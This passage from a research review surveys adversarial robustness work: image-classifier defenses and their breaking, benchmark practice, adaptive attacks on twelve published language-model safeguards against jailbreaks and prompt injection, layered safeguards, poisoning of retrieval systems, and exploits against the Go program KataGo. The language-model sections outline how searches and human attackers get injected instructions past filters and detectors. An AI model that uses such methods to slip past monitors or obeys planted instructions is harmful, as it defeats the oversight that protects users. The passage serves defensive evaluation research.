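| L∞, radius 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, radius 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, radius 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best setting | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L∞ training at radii of 4 and 8 roughly tripled the network's average score against attacks not used in training. Larger radii raised the L∞ score further but lowered that average. A developer who tuned the radius by the L∞ score alone would choose 16 and lose about 5 points of average robustness to other attacks. Training against one type of change can also make a network less robust to others, which *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports happened in some cases with elastic warping of the image.

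### Training against several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to add the missing attacks to the inner loop. Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each training image and trained on whichever result had the highest loss. They then let the attacker choose the most damaging type for each test image. A single network can't be expected to do better on that test than a specialist, a network trained against only one type, does on the hardest type, so the weakest specialist's accuracy serves as the ceiling in this table:

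| Dataset and attack types | Ceiling set by specialists | One network trained on all types | Same network, blended attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L∞, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |
| MNIST: L∞ and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

The combined networks did far better than any specialist against the same choice of attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the L∞ specialist kept only 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between L∞ changes and rotations. But every combined network fell short of the ceiling. The gap was 5 to 8 points in three cases and 19 points on MNIST with three distances, where gradient masking made the training attacks less effective. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

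Tramèr and Boneh proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and d weak features that each correlate only slightly with it, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

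An L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can barely move the strong feature but can shift every weak one, changing their average sum from 300 to −300. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but using that budget on the weak features would lower their average sum only from 300 to 298. A classifier can resist the L∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by relying on the weak ones.

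No cleverer combination of features helps. When the L∞ attacker alters an example labeled +1, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. When the L1 attacker alters an example labeled −1, the result looks exactly the same. Whatever the classifier answers, it is right about one and wrong about the other, so

$$\text{accuracy under } L_\infty+\text{accuracy under } L_1\le 1$$

and the average of the two is no better than a coin toss. Photographs are evidently kinder than this, since the combined network on CIFAR-10 kept more than 60% under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh themselves caution that such simple distributions need not show that the problem is inevitable in practice.

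The last column of the table shows results against an attacker who blends two types of attack, for example a partial rotation followed by a weaker L∞ change. For a linear classifier, blending L∞ and L1 changes doesn't help the attacker. If one attack can lower the classifier's score by a and the other by b, a blend lowers it by a weighted average of the two, which is never more than the larger. This rule doesn't hold for rotations, and blending them with L∞ changes lowered the networks' accuracy by another 10 to 21 points. Training on a list of attacks thus left the networks vulnerable even to combinations of those attacks.

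Training against more types of attack does not necessarily give more general protection. Kang and colleagues trained networks jointly against L∞ and L2 attacks, using twice as much computation as L2 training alone. The best average score under the six unforeseen attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Is a fixed radius a useful test?

The main argument for a fixed radius is that it lets laboratories compare results and measure progress. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models at the same radius with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, where the limit is an L∞ radius of 8/255. The best classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly, about 30 points more than the 45.8% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, at the same radius. Wong and colleagues describe the attack used for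 the 2017 network's figure as weaker than their own, so the real improvement is probably somewhat larger.

The benchmark also shows that robust models lose accuracy on unaltered images. The best robust model has 93.6% accuracy on them, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5%. Where Bunzel could compare a robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust model was on average about 8 points less accurate.

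A single accuracy figure is still an average over images. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) created weak spots by giving 1% of the training images a plausible wrong label. They searched within the usual radius for changes that would restore the correct answer. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabeled images that the network had learned, compared with a 36.82% attack success rate on ordinary images. This shows that a network can have very fragile regions that hardly affect its benchmark score, but the higher figure does not estimate how often real images fail, because mislabeled images are an artificial case.

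The objection to the fixed radius is more about whether real attackers would keep to it than about measurement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of a situation where they apply. Goodfellow, who had helped introduce FGSM, was a co-author. Few attackers seem to fit the L∞ rules. Advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers come fairly close, because the advertisement must still look right to customers. But they don't have to stop at 8/255, and they can also redesign the advertisement.

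This objection is stronger against treating 75.28% as an estimate of safety than against using it to rank training methods. But the ranking matters outside the benchmark only if progress within the radius carries over to other attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in an expanded version of the paper on unforeseen adversaries, tested this on the full ImageNet with eight attacks, including snow, pixelation and overlaid colored polygons. Some of the protection did carry over. L∞ training raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy under the eight attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, and L2 training raised it to 13.9%.

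Across networks, accuracy under L∞ attacks was a poor predictor of accuracy under the other eight attacks. An L∞-trained ConvNeXt had 58.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and averaged 22.3% under the others. A larger ConvNeXt, trained on more data but without adversarial training, had 0.0% under L∞ attacks and averaged 19.2% under the others. These averages overstate robustness against a real attacker, who can choose the method that works best. The polygon attack reduced the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 2.5%, and the compression attack reduced the larger network's to 0.0%.

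## Why do defenses that pass their authors' tests fail against attacks designed for them?

Defenses can also fail within the limits their authors set, when an attacker keeps to the agreed radius and distance measure but designs the attack for that particular defense. In most cases researchers have examined, the defense had stopped one kind of search from finding damaging inputs, but the inputs still existed.

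### Three surveys of image defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods for detecting and rejecting altered images. Two of them trained a neural network to tell altered digits from ordinary ones, and caught about 98% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the attacker treated it and the classifier as one network and searched for images that fooled both. The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than an undefended network required. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against such an attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

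A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose authors all claimed white-box robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defense's design. One-step training, by contrast, produces masking as a side effect of learning. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training.

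Shattered gradients, one of three kinds of obfuscated gradients, are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that can't be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones and four zeros. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient attack no direction in which to change the pixel. But raising a pixel from 0.68 to the next threshold, 0.7, does change its encoding, and that increase of 0.02 is within the usual radius of 0.031. To find such changes, the attackers ran the real encoding forward and replaced it with a smooth ramp only when they computed gradients.

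Stochastic gradients occur when the defense makes random choices. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice did not reliably show how to fool the classifier under another. Its authors' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these choices and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on the full range of choices "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over random samples of the choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

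The third kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, appears when a defense runs a long chain of computations. Over 100 stages, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at each stage shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while multiplying by 1.1 increases it to nearly 14,000 times its original size. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to move each image toward more typical ones, had such a chain. PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attackers approximated the chain instead of differentiating through it, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

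Obfuscation also interferes with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding's designers combined it with training against seven steps of their own attack and measured 80% accuracy. The stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that ordinary PGD training gave at the same radius. Training had used an attack that the encoding disabled, so it never included the images that could make the network fail. The designers' own results showed that their white-box attack was too weak, because images computed on a different network had reduced accuracy further, to 67%.

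Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed this pattern among five signs of obfuscated gradients. Two others are that one-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones, and that allowing larger perturbations doesn't make attacks more successful. Researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defense can show none of them and still obfuscate gradients.

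By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defense tested it against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defenses they chose from leading conferences. Many authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

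One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant it to destroy gradient information. Tiny changes to the image switch different activations on and off, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. The defense's claimed accuracy was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients over thousands of nearby points, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training would have worked better alone.

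### What AutoAttack standardized

If every defense needs its own attack, readers can't judge a new defense until somebody has spent weeks trying to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for all defenses. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration, so defenders can't weaken the test, even accidentally, by choosing poor settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients.

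One of the PGD versions also fixes a problem with the usual loss. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.87, and the loss has a usable gradient. If a defender multiplies every score by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein's alternative uses only ratios of score differences. For a correctly classified image with the three highest scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, it is

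$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

In the example, this equals −0.5 before and after the multiplication, so rescaling can't hide the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the authors had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not consider it the strongest possible attack.

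Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) excluded classifiers from the *RobustBench* leaderboard if they had zero gradients, random components, or an optimization loop that runs on each input. The researchers knew of no standard test that worked reliably for such models. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The researchers also added a warning flag for results that look untrustworthy and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

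Two later cases show what can happen outside those restrictions. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomized combination of models that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and attributes this to gradient masking rather than real robustness. The second defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Running PGD for 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. Computing the attack on a copy with a simpler voting rule reduced it to 32.6%, and averaging over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%. More steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

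That attack used only known techniques. The first version of the evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the permitted radius, and Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found it. The corrected attack still broke most of the defense, but the bug shows that attackers' work needs checking too.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts them. It presents a program that assembles attacks from known components to suit each defense. In tests on 24 defenses, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. For images, building a useful defense has since been harder than breaking one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*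 (2026) concludes that no current defense combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Developers of language-model safeguards mostly went back to static tests. They reused published collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran an unmodified general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. In October 2025 they reported attacks on twelve published defenses, and they presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

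All their attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some text, score the result, keep the most promising attempts, and use them to write the next ones. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks estimate which words to change from the model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for text and used them on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, with higher rewards for attempts that come closer to the goal.
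- Search keeps a population of attack texts and has a language model rewrite the best ones, with a budget of 800 queries per test case.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The defenses also fall into four groups. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model through training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

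Seven of the twelve defenses can be added to any agent (a model that uses tools such as email). Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo with several underlying models. The table shows attack success rates for two models from 2025, and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent still completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
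|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

The widest gap for the prompting defenses is between a static attack success rate of about 1% and an adaptive rate above 95%. The 1% was measured with Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, but the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time on Meta SecAlign alone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered static success only from 30% to 28%. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defense, so a developer who tested a new defense on that model with that attack would have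 measured a perfect score whatever the defense did.

PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, holding the attack success rate to 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard both noticeably reduced the attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome this, since they ran the search only once per test case and its results vary a lot between runs. They did not test this, so the defenses may have had some real effect on GPT-5 Mini.

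The remaining five defenses did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and the gradient attack 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 2% for static attacks.

People were better attackers than the programs. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors together succeeded in all. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case while the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. In image research, by contrast, simple programs find damaging changes far better than any person can.

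Zhan and colleagues (2025) had obtained similar results for agents a few months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they adapted attacks to eight defenses, including detectors, paraphrasing and adversarial fine-tuning, and bypassed all eight with success rates above 50%.

### Training against a simulated text attacker

StruQ and Meta SecAlign are trained on attacks that their developers generated with fixed rules and optimization programs. Nasr and colleagues compare these defenses' failure to that of image models trained on precomputed or weak attacks. They argue that training gives meaningful robustness only if the attack is optimized against the current model inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack the loop uses. But running the attack inside the loop isn't enough by itself. Data Sentinel and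 R2D2 both did this and still failed.

Data Sentinel checks a text for prompt injections by using a second language model as bait. The system tells this model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the key, the system classifies the text as safe. Otherwise, the model has presumably followed instructions in the text. The developers fine-tuned the model with a min-max objective, as in adversarial training for images, so that it would react strongly even to injections optimized to avoid detection. They reported that Data Sentinel caught nearly all attacks, including their own adaptive ones and GCG, a well-known gradient attack on text.

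Nasr and colleagues tested the defense on two tasks, classifying text as positive or negative and detecting spam. The attacker had to make the main model perform one task when the user had asked for the other, without alerting the detector. Their reinforcement-learning attacker achieved over 80% accuracy on the task it wanted, in both directions, about what it would achieve with no defense. The successful texts redefined the terms of the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the detector still repeated its key and raised no alarm.

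The attacker needed time to discover this. At first the system refused all the attacker's simple attempts, and the attack scores stayed uniformly low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who stopped early would have recorded another failed attack. Scores rose more gradually against other defenses, so the length of an unsuccessful search does not reliably predict whether a longer one would succeed.

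R2D2 is a chatbot that Mazeika and colleagues trained against the GCG attack for *HarmBench* (2024), a set of tests for harmful requests. GCG adds a short string to a request and changes it piece by piece, using gradients to choose the replacements. A standard run optimizes a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. That is far too slow to repeat for every training example, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of attack strings and improved them a little at a time as the model changed. R2D2 resisted GCG well.

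*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) then broke R2D2 with random search, which changes parts of the added string at random and keeps any change that makes a compliant answer more likely. The attack combined random search with a prompt style to which R2D2 was unusually vulnerable, and succeeded on 100% of the test requests. Random search is cruder than GCG, but it worked because the attackers also changed the surrounding prompt, which the GCG training had left fixed.

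The inner loop approximates the worst attack less closely in these two cases than in PGD training on images, because no known text attack comes as close as PGD does, and GCG covers only one narrow kind of change. A min-max objective is only as good as the attacker in its inner loop. Two defenses are too few to prove that such training must fail for language models, but they show that a min-max objective does not guarantee robustness.

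### Layered safeguards

Many companies stack several safeguards, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that two layers let through, and ρ the correlation between their failures. If both layers see the same inputs, the share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two layers of defense each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks pass both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. The second layer still helps, but much less than with independent failures.

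Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards separately and together. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected chatbot. Their main attack surrounded each of 100 harmful requests with fluent sentences adapted to each safeguard. One safeguard, a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, blocked every prompt with a garbled string of the kind GCG produces but none of the fluent ones. Another, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks, which had moved the probe's readings into the range of harmless prompts.

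Only the guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize unsafe text, made a large difference. It reduced attack success from 74% to 3%, although the attacker could check candidates against it during the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the search's budget. It succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, so the change of method mattered more than a much larger budget. The guard model still stopped most attacks of both kinds, so the defense partly succeeded, at least against two attackers with modest resources.

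They found no pair of safeguards that failed together more often than two independent runs of the same attack on an undefended model would suggest. Much of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defense. The layers still aren't independent, but their shared failures can't be traced to particular pairs of mechanisms. The drawback of stacking was clearer. The assembled system wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, while the separate measurements had predicted 60%.

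Layers can also share a weakness through the material they read. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defense for systems that look up documents before answering, to protect them from attackers who plant false documents in the collection. The first layer screens each document as it enters, the second ranks the retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies. Together, the layers reduced a published attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

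Mohanty and colleagues then attacked their own system. Changing only the format of the false documents got all 500 of them past the first layer. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defense. The three language models gave no independent protection because they all read the same retrieved documents. In one setting, their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost every time. The designers had also calculated that the later layers would work as long as false documents made up less than half of those retrieved. In the main experiment, the real limit was about 21%, so one false document in five nearly reached it.

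### What the attackers knew

Defenders can reasonably object that some of these attackers had information a real attacker might lack. In the tests of filters, Nasr and colleagues gave the search program the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a company would normally hide. Their reinforcement-learning attacker received each paper's description of its defense and scored its attempts partly with the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Someone who hides instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent read them.

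The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to an instruction in the untrusted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the defense was already weak against an attack search that had no information about this design, which succeeded 76% of the time. A search that used the design succeeded 95% of the time, with instructions that took effect only in the real run.

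The human competitors didn't know which defenses they faced, or whether there were any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live and see at once whether an attempt had worked. Their results are therefore a better reply to the objection about knowledge than to the one about feedback. A real attacker may be able to get similar feedback by practicing on a private copy of the same product, depending on how the company deploys it.

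A defense can also make attacks harder without stopping them. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the competitors' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would need about 28 times as many attempts. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, MELON made no such difference. Researchers disagree about whether making attacks harder should count as robustness.

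Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. PIGuard stopped every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the probability filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack stopped every garbled string. Such attacks are common because anyone can copy them. A developer who claims only to block known attacks can support that claim with a static test, provided the same attacks succeed when the defense is off.

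The twelve defenses also don't represent all those available. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was certain to fail against these systems in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems can handle only some kinds of work, since an agent often has to read a document before it can decide what to do next.

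## Does repeating attack and defense produce a robust system?

Developers who learn of a successful attack can train their system to resist it, search for another attack, and repeat. If the search eventually found nothing, the system might be robust. Researchers have followed this loop in most detail in the board game Go. Go should be a favorable case because a perfect strategy exists in theory, so a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse. Image classifiers, by contrast, have lost accuracy on unaltered images when made robust.

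### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search explores likely moves and replies, and the visit count is the number of positions it examines before each move. More visits make KataGo stronger. A network from December 2023 played at an estimated superhuman level with only 64 visits.

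KataGo learned by playing against itself, a kind of adversarial training in which the simulated adversary is a copy of the program. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far KataGo was from that ideal by training a second network to beat a frozen copy of it. This attacker had to follow the rules of Go and could query KataGo's network about any position, but it could not read the network's weights.

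The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a new attacker against the patched program. This second attacker found the cyclic attack.

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and adjacent stones of one color form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it doesn't detect the danger until too late and loses the whole ring at once.

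The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, but otherwise it plays badly. FAR AI, the research nonprofit where several of the team worked, reports in *Human games* that a team member who was a novice at Go beat the attacker convincingly. The attacker was at some disadvantage in thatMatch because its search modeled the novice as KataGo.

Wang and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability:

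$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)-u^{*}$$

Here π is KataGo's strategy, π′ is an attacker's strategy, u is the attacker's average result, and u* is the result when both sides play perfectly. If the players take each color equally often, u* is a win rate of 50%, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points, given the attacker that wins 97% of its games. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a game as large as Go.

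A program's results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to how well it does against an attacker trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an attacker trained to beat it, though the experiment included only one such attack per program.

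### Training on known positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using hand-written cyclic positions as the starting point for about 0.1% of the program's self-play games. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. The original attacker's win rate against the resulting networks fell to 0%.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then continued training a descendant of that attacker against the defended networks. The new attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. It still used a ring, but nearly always with the same distinctive shape inside.

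Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that the attacker had effectively lost survives. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built larger rings. At 4,096 visits, it won 75% of games against the newest network, compared with the earlier ring attacker's 65% against the older one. At 65,536 visits, it won 56%.

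People can use these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attackers' games and beat the December 2023 network without computer assistance. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* reports that the narrower ring attack took more than 20 attempts to succeed at 512 visits, while the larger ring attack succeeded on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

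Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that someone has noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the loop of attack and defense, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they first trained KataGo on games in which it played the latest attacker 18% of the time and itself the rest of the time to preserve its ordinary skill. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

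After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against. At 256 visits, each new version quickly came to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and it still resisted earlier ones. The final version was slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

Three attackers that the final version had not met were more successful:

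- One continued the loop's own line of attackers. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.
- One started from an early training snapshot that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. It won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- One started from the original cyclic attacker. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

An attacker's 42% win rate is not evidence of weakness under the exploitability formula, because a perfect player could lose that often to another perfect player. But these attackers don't play well. Tseng and colleagues also use a standard they call human robustness, which requires that a program not make game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Every defended version of KataGo failed this standard, since an amateur could find the right reply to these attacks virtually every time.

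The low win rates at 4,096 visits are evidence of partial success. The original attacker had improved rapidly against high-visit opponents once it discovered the ring, while both newly started attackers stopped improving. More training might still have helped them, since the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred days of processor time before its breakthrough. Tseng and colleagues therefore did not conclude that the final version was safe at high search, and the 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that it was not.

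The loop's attackers were also limited. Games against a high-visit KataGo take a lot of compute, so in rounds five to eight the attackers trained against versions using at most 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues were unsure whether such weak attackers gave KataGo anything useful to learn from. Each attacker also began as a copy of the previous one, which probably kept the loop from exploring very different strategies. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this loop than against loops in general.

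### A different kind of network

The third defense changed the network's architecture. KataGo and several other Go programs with the same weakness use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one.

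The new program played at about the level of a top human professional at 32,768 visits and at an estimated superhuman level at 65,536. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The researchers isolated the fault with a test position on a smaller board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly. The convolutional design was therefore not the sole cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust to cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

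### Shapes instead of a concept

Tseng and colleagues' explanation is that KataGo learned to handle particular ring positions without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured. Over the nine rounds, the attackers varied the ring's size and location, and especially the group inside it. The second-round attacker put a very large group there, several attackers in the middle rounds used small groups, and the last used a small diamond. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to beat them separately.

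This diagnosis rests mainly on win rates and game records, since the researchers didn't identify the faulty rule inside the network. It also fits well with a result against the December 2023 network, which had learned from a different collection of cyclic positions. The last attacker trained against the nine-round version won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against that network too, so the two collections had left some of the same gaps.

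A similar shift occurred in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on a program that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training reduced the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

### Comparing the cost of attack and defense

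An attacker could always win half its games against KataGo by training an equally strong copy. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure the compute used to train an attacker as a percentage of the compute used to train its target. A percentage far below 100% suggests that the attacker found a specific weakness. The table gives compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by one V100 graphics processor. "New training" excludes the compute used to train the earlier attacker from which each one started.

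| Target and attacker | New training | Attacker's total | Target's total | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, original ring | 2,223 | 2,223 | 21,681 | 10% |
| December 2023 network, gift | 1,697 | 1,861 | 33,482 | 6% |
| December 2023 network, narrow ring | 1,098 | 4,476 | 33,482 | 13% |
| May 2024 network, large ring | 293 | 3,671 | 41,511 | 9% |
| Nine-round version, attacker from early snapshot | 1,237 | 1,401 | 28,296 | 5% |
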